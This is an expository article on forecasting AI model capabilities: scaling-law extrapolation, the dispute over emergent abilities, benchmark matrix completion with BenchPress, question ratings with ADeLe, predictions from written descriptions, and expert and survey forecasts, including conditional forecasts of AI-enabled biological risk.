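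C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models' results. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a model trained with a hundred-thousandth of the planned compute, 3 for one with a ten-thousandth, and 2.25 for one with a thousandth. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.75. The planned model is three more tenfold increases away, so its predicted value is 2.25 × 0.75³, or about 0.95. These values correspond to a typical pass rate of about 11% for the best small model and a predicted 39% for the planned one.

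OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted. It left out the 15 hardest problems. A small model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The method therefore fails on problems that small models cannot solve, which are usually the ones that matter in safety work.

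OpenAI hoped that registering such predictions before training would become "a common goal in the field". Later research suggests that OpenAI's success was hard to repeat. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar exercise with Pythia-12B, a much smaller open model. The forecasts were useful only if the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated across a thousandfold difference in compute.

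Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used different models and a different number of answer options.

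The 39% comes from one collection of mostly older tasks, so it should not be read as the chance that any given forecast will succeed. Some of the apparent failures also have simple explanations. The BoolQ task, for example, seemed to have no trend in one of the studies because the models were too similar to each other. Still, a developer can't assume that a new test will have a smooth trend, and has to check with its own models first.

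The approach that has held up best predicts a model's loss first, then uses the loss to predict its score. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they share the same pretraining data. This helps developers much more than regulators, who have neither the data nor the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting test scores from scale as an open challenge.

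### The dispute over sudden jumps

If an ability is absent from every small model but appears in a large one, a curve fitted to the small models' scores will not predict it. Jason Wei and colleagues reported many such cases in 2022 and called them emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an emergent ability as one where performance is no better than random up to a certain scale and then rises well above random.

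Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the full answer right 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). At 70% per token the figure is 3%, at 80% it is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Per-token accuracy rises in equal steps, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted such results with a continuous measure, most of the jumps disappeared.

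This explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on two multiple-choice exams. Its measures included the probability the model gave the correct option, which can rise gradually even while the model keeps choosing the wrong one. The jump still appeared once the loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that some jumps remain in Schaeffer and colleagues' replotted results, such as those in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at once in small models, though it is unclear whether this carries over to models thousands of times larger.

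By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but does not remove it. Trends can also reverse. The GPT-4 report includes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. Extending that trend would have predicted a poor result, but GPT-4 did very well.

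Based on Schaeffer's argument, forecasters should, where possible, extrapolate a measure that moves gradually, such as the probability of a correct answer or the success rate on each step, and then convert it into the final score. OpenAI did much the same with the logarithm of the pass rate. Outsiders who see only the published scores often can't do this, but testers can make it easier by recording partial progress.

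A jump in the score can still matter when the underlying skill rises smoothly. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and all of them must succeed, an unremarkable improvement from 80% to 90% success per step more than triples a model's chance of completing the attack. People preparing for such attacks need to forecast that chance.

### When the trend breaks

Forecasting from a curve fitted to past scores assumes that training methods will stay the same. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because OpenAI and others began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible time to make a forecast, so the small error is fairly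 reassuring. It also gives little support to the stronger claim that evaluations cannot forecast future models.

Detecting a change in trend quickly would help forecasters. Ho and colleagues built a detector for this and tested it on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated progress with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Such an alarm is a reason to refit the curve and look for a cause, but it is too weak to justify delaying a release by itself.

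Elicitation can change as well. Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%. If the early scores on a curve come from simple agents and the later ones from highly tuned agents, some of the apparent progress is due to better agents. A forecaster who extends that curve assumes that people will keep finding improvements of that size. Fitting separate curves for simple and highly tuned agents, as Pimpale and colleagues did, at least makes the assumption explicit.

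When scores approach a benchmark's maximum, forecasts become easy to get right but almost useless. If the best score is 95%, anyone can predict that the next one will be between 95% and 100%, and a much more capable model will score only a little higher than a slightly better one. Ho and colleagues' combined scale avoids this problem for a while because it includes harder benchmarks that still distinguish between models after scores on the easier ones reach their maximum. On that scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a forecast in units of general ability still has to be converted into terms that can be compared with a safety threshold.

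A simpler problem for forecasts based on training compute is that developers have stopped publishing the figure. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, in the same report that described its predictions for the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected records for 62 models and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Only seven models had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, far too few to establish how time horizon depends on compute. Costa did not try to include every model, but selection is unlikely to explain the gap, since the missing figures are concentrated among the companies with the most capable models.

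Time-horizon trends can be extrapolated without compute figures, but they depend on the version of the test. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the first version of its time-horizon tasks and version 1.1. On average, each doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, though with so few models the true factor could be anywhere from just over 2 to about 2.6. If a forecaster added new measurements to the end of an old series, progress could therefore appear to speed up when only the test had changed. Forecasters can avoid this by rerunning some of the older models on the new version and fitting the whole trend to results from that version.

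## Predicting a model's missing scores from the tests it has taken

Trends are most useful for models that don't exist yet. Once a model exists, someone has usually run it on a few tests, and a forecaster can use those scores to predict the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) developed a method for this at Microsoft Research, called BenchPress, and present it in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*.

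### Why scores on different benchmarks move together

A model that does well on graduate-level science questions usually does well on competition mathematics and programming too. The tests require many of the same skills, such as following a long question and reasoning through several steps, and training a larger model on better data tends to improve them all at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

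Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. The BenchPress data range from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to GPT-5.5, and almost any test would rank GPT-5.5 higher. The benchmarks would probably agree less if all the models were about equally advanced.

The rank of a table measures how simple such a pattern is. Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In a table of rank one, each model has one number for its strength, each benchmark has one weight, and multiplying the two gives the score. A single known score is then enough to work out the whole row. In a table of rank two, each model and each benchmark has two numbers, and the score is the sum of two products:

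score = (model's first number × benchmark's first weight) + (model's second number × benchmark's second weight)

Two known scores are now enough to work out the rest of the row, unless the two benchmarks have weights in the same proportion. No real table fits this pattern exactly, so "close to rank two" means that two numbers per model account for most of the differences between models, and the rest is noise or skill at particular tests.

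Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two pieces of evidence that their table has this structure. They hid some scores and predicted them using one, two, three or more numbers per model, and the error was smallest with two. Also, in blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variation.

The evidence from the complete blocks is weak because the blocks are small. One contains 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors were likely to explain most of the variation. The hidden-score test is better evidence, and two factors still gave the best predictions when the researchers removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted each one separately. But the test shows only how many factors are worth fitting with this much data. A third factor might exist but be impossible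 to estimate from so few scores.

The first factor is general capability. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank highest on it. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on this factor, so stronger models are predicted to do better on every benchmark. The second factor separates coding and long-document benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics benchmarks. It does not rank models by strength. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher on it than GPT-5.5.

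### Filling in an invented table

Suppose three models have taken four tests and a new model, D, has taken two of them. The table gives each score as a percentage and, in brackets, as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1.

| Model | Science | Coding | Mathematics | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% (−1) | 27% (−1) | 27% (−1) | 12% (−2) |
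| B | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) | 73% (1) | 73% (1) |
| C | 73% (1) | 88% (2) | 50% (0) | 73% (1) |
| D | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | ? | ? |

The log-odds of the first three models fit a rank-two pattern. Each model has one number for its strength (−1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C) and another for how far it leans towards mathematics over coding (0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C). Each test has a weight for each of these numbers, in the same order: 1 and 0 for science, 1 and −1 for coding, 1 and 1 for mathematics, and 2 and 1 for web search. Model C's log-odds for web search, for instance, are 1 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 1, which is a score of 73%.

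Model D's science score gives it a strength of 1. Its coding result of 0 must equal its strength minus its lean, so its lean is also 1. The pattern therefore predicts 1 + 1 = 2 for mathematics, a score of 88%, and 2 + 1 = 3 for web search, a score of 95%. The average scores of the other three models would have given 50% for mathematics and 53% for web search.

Alternating least squares estimates the models' strengths and leans and the tests' weights from the known scores. It starts with random numbers, then holds the weights fixed and chooses the strengths and leans that minimise the squared errors on the known cells. Next it holds the strengths and leans fixed and adjusts the weights in the same way. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Predicting a table's missing cells from its known ones is called matrix completion, and recommender systems use it to predict what people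 will like from the ratings they have already given.

### BenchPress step by step

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with developers' published documents on a few prominent models, looked up every other model those documents mentioned, and added scores from public leaderboards. The resulting table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but more than 92% of its cells were empty. They merged near-duplicate benchmarks, because predicting one version from another would have been too easy. They then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Of the 11,172 remaining cells, 2,604 (23.3%) contain a score.

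BenchPress fills in the rest in four steps:

1. It converts percentages to log-odds (the logit transform), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. Ratings that aren't percentages stay as they are.
2. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that every result shows how far a model is above or below average on that test.
3. It fits the pattern by alternating least squares, with a penalty that discourages large values, and averages the results from ten random starting points.
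4. It reverses the second and first steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

Since every benchmark averages zero after the second step, the formula for the third step reduces to:

predicted result = m + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here m is the model's average result on the tests it has taken, u₁ and u₂ are two other numbers for the model, and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's weights. Each model has three numbers, so BenchPress is slightly more flexible than a strict rank-two table.

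### How far off the predictions are

To measure the error, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the data. The median error was 4.6 points. Using each benchmark's average score as the prediction gave a median error of 10.0 points, and adjusting that average for the model's overall strength reduced the error only to about 8. The further reduction to 4.6 comes from accounting for which tests each model does well on.

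The method also works on other data. In August 2026 the researchers tested it again on an updated table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the median error was 4.4 points. On tables built from two independent collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever, the median error was 2.9 points. A baseline that predicted each benchmark's median had a median error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever.

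GPT-5.5 made similar predictions when the researchers gave it the target model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. The names may have helped it interpret what each test measures, or it may have memorized published scores. BenchPress is therefore the safer choice for checking how predictable a result was, though a forecaster who only wants the best guess could reasonably use GPT-5.5.

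A newly released model is harder to predict because the table has no scores for it. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, the researchers trained BenchPress only on older models, then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random. The middle column of the table gives the reported errors.

| Known scores | Median error, all 27 models | Median error, the ten models with at least 40 scores |
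|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points | 4.0 points |

These figures are too optimistic because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For example, Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. With ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors, which explains its reported error of half a point. The right-hand column, calculated from the researchers' results for each model, covers the ten models for which the zeros matter least. Even for these models, ten of the errors are zero, so the typical error with ten known scores is probably at least 4 points.

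### Choosing a small set of tests to run

If a tester can run only five benchmarks, it makes sense to choose the five that best predict the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built such a set by repeatedly adding the benchmark that most reduced the prediction error across the whole table. The five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Predictions from these five scores had a median error of 3.93 points.

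Some of those tests are expensive. When the researchers allowed only cheap ones, adding one benchmark at a time produced a set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (code editing), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (both competition mathematics), with an error of 4.55 points. They also tried all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap tests. The best had an error of 4.47 points, so adding one benchmark at a time loses very little accuracy.

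In both errors, the researchers again counted the known scores as perfect predictions, and they measured the errors on the same scores they used to choose the sets. A tester should expect somewhat worse results on new models and repeat the selection as the table grows.

The predictions are often good enough to compare models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order about 92% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the best models. Its predicted top tenth on a benchmark typically included 72% of the models that were actually in the top tenth.

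These sets are also poorly suited to questions about one dangerous capability, because each minimises the typical error across a table of mostly mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool-use tests. Someone worried about hacking would do better to choose the tests that best predict hacking scores, if there are enough such scores to identify those tests, or to run the hacking test itself.

### Estimating which predictions to trust

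Some predictions have much more data behind them than others, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate how far off each one is likely to be. It uses two kinds of evidence:

- **Disagreement between methods.** The network compares the BenchPress prediction with those from two other settings of BenchPress and 12 other methods. If they differ widely, the prediction is probably unreliable.
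- **Support in the table.** The network also considers how many scores the model and the benchmark have, how widely the benchmark's scores vary, and whether the table contains a similar model or a closely correlated benchmark.

The network learns from predictions of hidden scores, where the true error is known, and gives every prediction a risk score. BenchPress converts this into a trust probability, the estimated chance that the true score lies within a chosen number of points of the prediction. Predictions with low risk scores were more accurate, with a median error of 1.8 points in the lowest-risk fifth, compared with 4.6 overall.

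The risk score also determines the width of a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true score nine times out of ten. Suppose that, for 90% of the hidden scores, the error was at most 2.7 times the risk score. A new prediction of 60% with a risk score of 5 would then have an interval of 60 ± 13.5, or 46.5% to 73.5%. This procedure, called conformal calibration, works without assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

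The 27-point width in this invented example matches what the researchers report for their 90% intervals. Intervals are wider for a benchmark that few models have taken. In a separate experiment, even the 80% interval was 32 points wide when the researchers kept only five of a benchmark's scores. With 20 scores, it narrowed to 23 points.

In other experiments, errors grew when the researchers removed closely correlated benchmarks or trained the predictor only on the oldest models' scores. Removing every benchmark on the same subject as the one being predicted made no detectable difference, so tests on other subjects can predict a mathematics score well. But some correlations in the table are misleading. For example, GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a web-search test, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have taken both.

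### ADeLe: rating the questions

BenchPress can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, because it relies on other models' scores on that benchmark. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by studying the questions themselves. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven rate how much the question demands of cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five rate how much it demands of areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

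A language model assigns the ratings on scales from 0 to "5 or above", following written rules. For instance, a puzzle about where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and gave them to 15 models.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Its 18 abilities form its ability profile. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. BenchPress could predict a low score but could not explain it this way.

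For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each AI model instead of comparing the profiles directly. Each predictor estimated the AI model's probability of answering a question correctly, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They judged these estimates by the AUROC, the chance that a question the AI model solved received a higher probability than one it failed. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a baseline that gives every question the AI model's average success rate scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

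The AUROC averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model the researchers trained to predict success from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something general about difficulty. But ADeLe's own AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study, which suggests that predictions are least reliable for the models that matter most in safety work.

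Microsoft's *ADeLe* claims an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The study reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, but AUROC doesn't measure the share of predictions that are correct. The difference matters because accuracy can be high without any insight. The model o1 solved 84% of the questions, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate.

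The scales will also need harder questions to measure more capable models. The strongest models solved a fair share of the questions rated 5 or above, and Zhou and colleagues had few such questions. Ratings can still help people choose between tests. According to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, one benchmark meant to measure logical reasoning also requires specialised knowledge, and TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, has only questions of medium difficulty.

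### PRECOG: predicting from a description

The third method needs only a written description of the experiment, with no results from the model. Park and colleagues tested it on PRECOG (now called EVALCAST), their collection of 2,290 results from 1,519 papers. GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average, a smaller error than always guessing the average score would give.

GPT-5's accuracy can't be mainly due to memorization of published results. To rule out prior exposure as far as possible, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from 52 new papers and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its predictions missed by 15.0 points on average, or 14.1 with web search, while the baseline missed by 25.5. Its 23 most confident predictions missed by 9.3 points.

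In about a third of its 100 worst predictions, GPT-5 stayed too close to the score a model would get by guessing at random. In another third, it underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps of reasoning, which is a serious weakness for predicting dangerous capabilities such as multi-step cyberattacks.

The table compares the three methods with their baselines.

| Method | Information about the model | Result | Baseline |
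|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | Its scores on some other benchmarks | Median error of 4.6 points | 10.0 points |
| ADeLe | Its answers to thousands of rated questions | AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks | 0.5 |
| PRECOG (GPT-5 with search) | Its name and how the testers prompted it | Average error of 14.1 points on new papers | 25.5 points |

The errors of BenchPress and PRECOG are both in points but are not directly comparable. One is a median and the other an average, which gives large misses more weight. Park and colleagues also tested predictions only for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

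### What a small typical error can hide

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few very large errors would dominate the average. That is reasonable for saving money on routine testing, but in safety work the rare large errors are the ones that matter. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% on a hacking test, and BenchPress predicts 40%. With a 27-point interval, the true score could easily be anywhere from 26.5% to 53.5%, so the developer has to run the test. A prediction of 15% would give the developer a better reason to postpone the test.

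Even then, the interval is only trustworthy if the model resembles those already in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model unlike any of the others, and its typical error varied about fortyfold across models. If a developer trained a model intensively on finding security flaws, its hacking ability could rise far above the level expected from its science and mathematics scores, and BenchPress's prediction would probably be too low.

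A prediction can still be useful after the test. A score far above the prediction might mean that the model has a new ability or that its training data included the questions. A score far below it might mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Either is a good reason to investigate, though about one result in ten will fall outside a 90% prediction interval by chance.

**Very few dangerous-capability tests are in the data.** The clearest example among the 133 benchmarks is CyberGym, a set of 1,507 cybersecurity tasks, and there is no category for biological or chemical weapons. The table includes a general safety suite, but it was the hardest benchmark to predict from any other single one. Its highest correlation with another benchmark was 0.62, while the median of these highest correlations across all benchmarks was 0.97. ADeLe and PRECOG also mostly concern ordinary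 benchmarks. All three methods predict how well a model performs a task. Propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave, are the subject of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) and need separate tests.

The missing scores may also differ from the known ones, because developers choose which scores to publish. Researchers can check predictions only against published scores. BenchPress will tend to predict scores that are too high if developers leave out weak results, and too low if they leave out alarmingly high scores on a hacking test.

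About four in five of the scores come from material published by developers, who choose their own prompts, harnesses and reasoning budgets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points, which is more than their median error. Some of that error therefore comes from differences in method, which no predictor could account for without knowing how each test was run. Because of these differences, BenchPress predicts roughly the score that would be publicly reported, and an independent tester using a single method for every model could get a noticeably different one.

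## Asking people, and how accurate they have been

Extending a curve requires past scores, and many questions that matter in governance have none. Forecasters have to ask people, for example, whether beginners with a chatbot will succeed in a laboratory, or how a company will rate its own model's risk. People can also allow for things that a curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a rumoured release.

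### Gathering forecasts and combining them

The cheapest method is an open survey, which anyone can answer. AI Digest's survey about 2025 drew 421 people, most of whom heard of it on X or through a newsletter. An organiser who wants more control can select a panel of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others.

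Many studies also include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about world politics. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011, with 100 to 150 questions a year. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), participants earned $150 for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, and competed for a place on a 20-name leaderboard. Other forecasts come from public websites. Metaculus lets participants revise their probabilities while a question is open. On prediction markets such as Manifold, participants trade on the answer, and the price serves as the group's probability.

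The usual way to combine answers is to take the median, the middle value. Suppose five people predict that the best score on a benchmark will be 30%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 95%. The median is 50% and the mean is 56%. If the highest forecast were 65% instead, the mean would fall to 50% but the median would stay the same. The median therefore protects well against careless answers, but it gives no extra weight to someone who may know something the others don't.

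When several people's probabilities are averaged, the resulting forecast always gets a Brier score at least as good as the average of their individual scores. Suppose two people give an event a 40% and an 80% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores (the squared differences from 1, so lower is better) are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average of their forecasts, 60%, scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, their individual scores average 0.40 and the 60% forecast scores 0.36.

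Combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares, and it doesn't show whether people agree for the same reason. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each then learns something that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Their median forecast is 80%. If they read the same news story, that is still right. If they learned independent things, someone who knew both would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%.

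In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. The median forecasts were more accurate than those of individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. But the individuals did not beat two mechanical rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", and the medians did not clearly beat the second. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

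A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Anyone who commissions a panel should therefore ask each member for a range and publish the spread of answers along with the median.

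The wording of the questions needs care too. For one early LEAP question, members predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. Someone can be certain that a quarter of the panel will pick the fastest scenario without thinking that scenario has a 25% chance of coming true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* confused these predicted shares with probabilities, and the Institute corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

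Language models can now make forecasts too, at very little cost. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an automated system whose accuracy its makers could not distinguish from that of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, however, reports that bots on Metaculus come close to the community's combined forecast but still do worse than the site's professional forecasters.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's respondents were not a representative sample of experts. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

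The table shows how accurate the respondents' forecasts were. If they judged their uncertainty well, about four in five of their 80% intervals should contain the result.

| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3's announcement) | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
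| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

All five medians were closer to the result than the starting score was, and two were almost exact, although the organisers had to improvise rules to settle some of the results. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky because two errors nearly cancelled. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

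Epoch AI's reviewer expected models to score well over 50% on FrontierMath and thought 75% was reasonable, since about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. He later concluded that the difficulty levels did not reliably predict which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument.

Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were about as accurate as those from Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves, which gave 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench. Both sets of forecasts were off in the same direction. On RE-Bench, the respondents were far closer than the curve, but that curve was for a simple agent.

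The intervals were about as wide as they should have been. This may not hold for all respondents, because fewer than four in ten gave a usable interval, and they were probably the more careful ones. A single surprising result also makes many people's intervals wrong at once, so the 130 intervals for Cybench are much weaker evidence than 130 independent forecasts would be. The OSWorld figure may date from before Epoch AI corrected that result.

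**The forecast for Cybench had the largest error, at 20 points.** Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had left and suggested two causes. Some respondents reasoned from how hard the puzzles seemed instead of extending the trend in past scores. Many also expected developers to keep quiet about high hacking scores, but the top score came from a developer. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic rebuilt 39 of the 40 tasks and that its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them.

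The starting score probably contributed to the error too, because the organisers had overlooked an earlier result of 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median forecast would have been 72% and the error half as large.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, but respondents had sensible reasons for expecting a higher score. Developers were training their models to do well on this benchmark, and scores had reached the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the result was not closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems had capped the score, because the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

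The same respondents also predicted OpenAI's risk ratings, which at the time ran from low through medium and high to critical.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
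| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Three answers are too few to judge anyone's probabilities, since an event with a 30% chance happens fairly often. The written explanations are more informative. Under OpenAI's definition, a model posed a high biological or chemical risk if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats were a long way off, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but they paid too little attention to the second criterion.

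However, the rating is a company's judgement about its model and doesn't show how many beginners could make a weapon. The outcome therefore doesn't fully support Epoch AI's conclusion that the respondents underestimated how much models help non-experts.

### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

A forecast that a model will pass a biology test is of limited use to anyone who doesn't know what a pass would mean. Conditional forecasts address this by giving the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study that collected such forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters.

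The participants first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios, each assuming that language models had shown a particular capability. In the test-based scenarios, the test took place in the first quarter of 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

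This design separates disagreement about whether a capability will arrive from disagreement about how much it would matter, which people often mix up. It can also show which tests are worth running. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, participants estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI development. When they assumed that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median estimate rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Results above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a day, would hardly have changed the estimates, because many participants already expected models to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027.

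The two numbers in a conditional forecast also limit how likely the forecaster can consistently think the capability is. The overall risk should equal the average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the capability is. Someone who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can't give the capability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly, but people in this study did think the capability was far off, and most did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030.

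The Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare virologists with current models. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, only months after the survey. o3's average score on the test was 43.8%. Models had probably also achieved another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

The participants were therefore wrong by more than five years about something that was close to happening. The researchers could perhaps have prevented much of this error by first running the best available models on the test and showing everyone the scores. AI Digest's respondents saw a starting score for every benchmark, and their errors were all much smaller.

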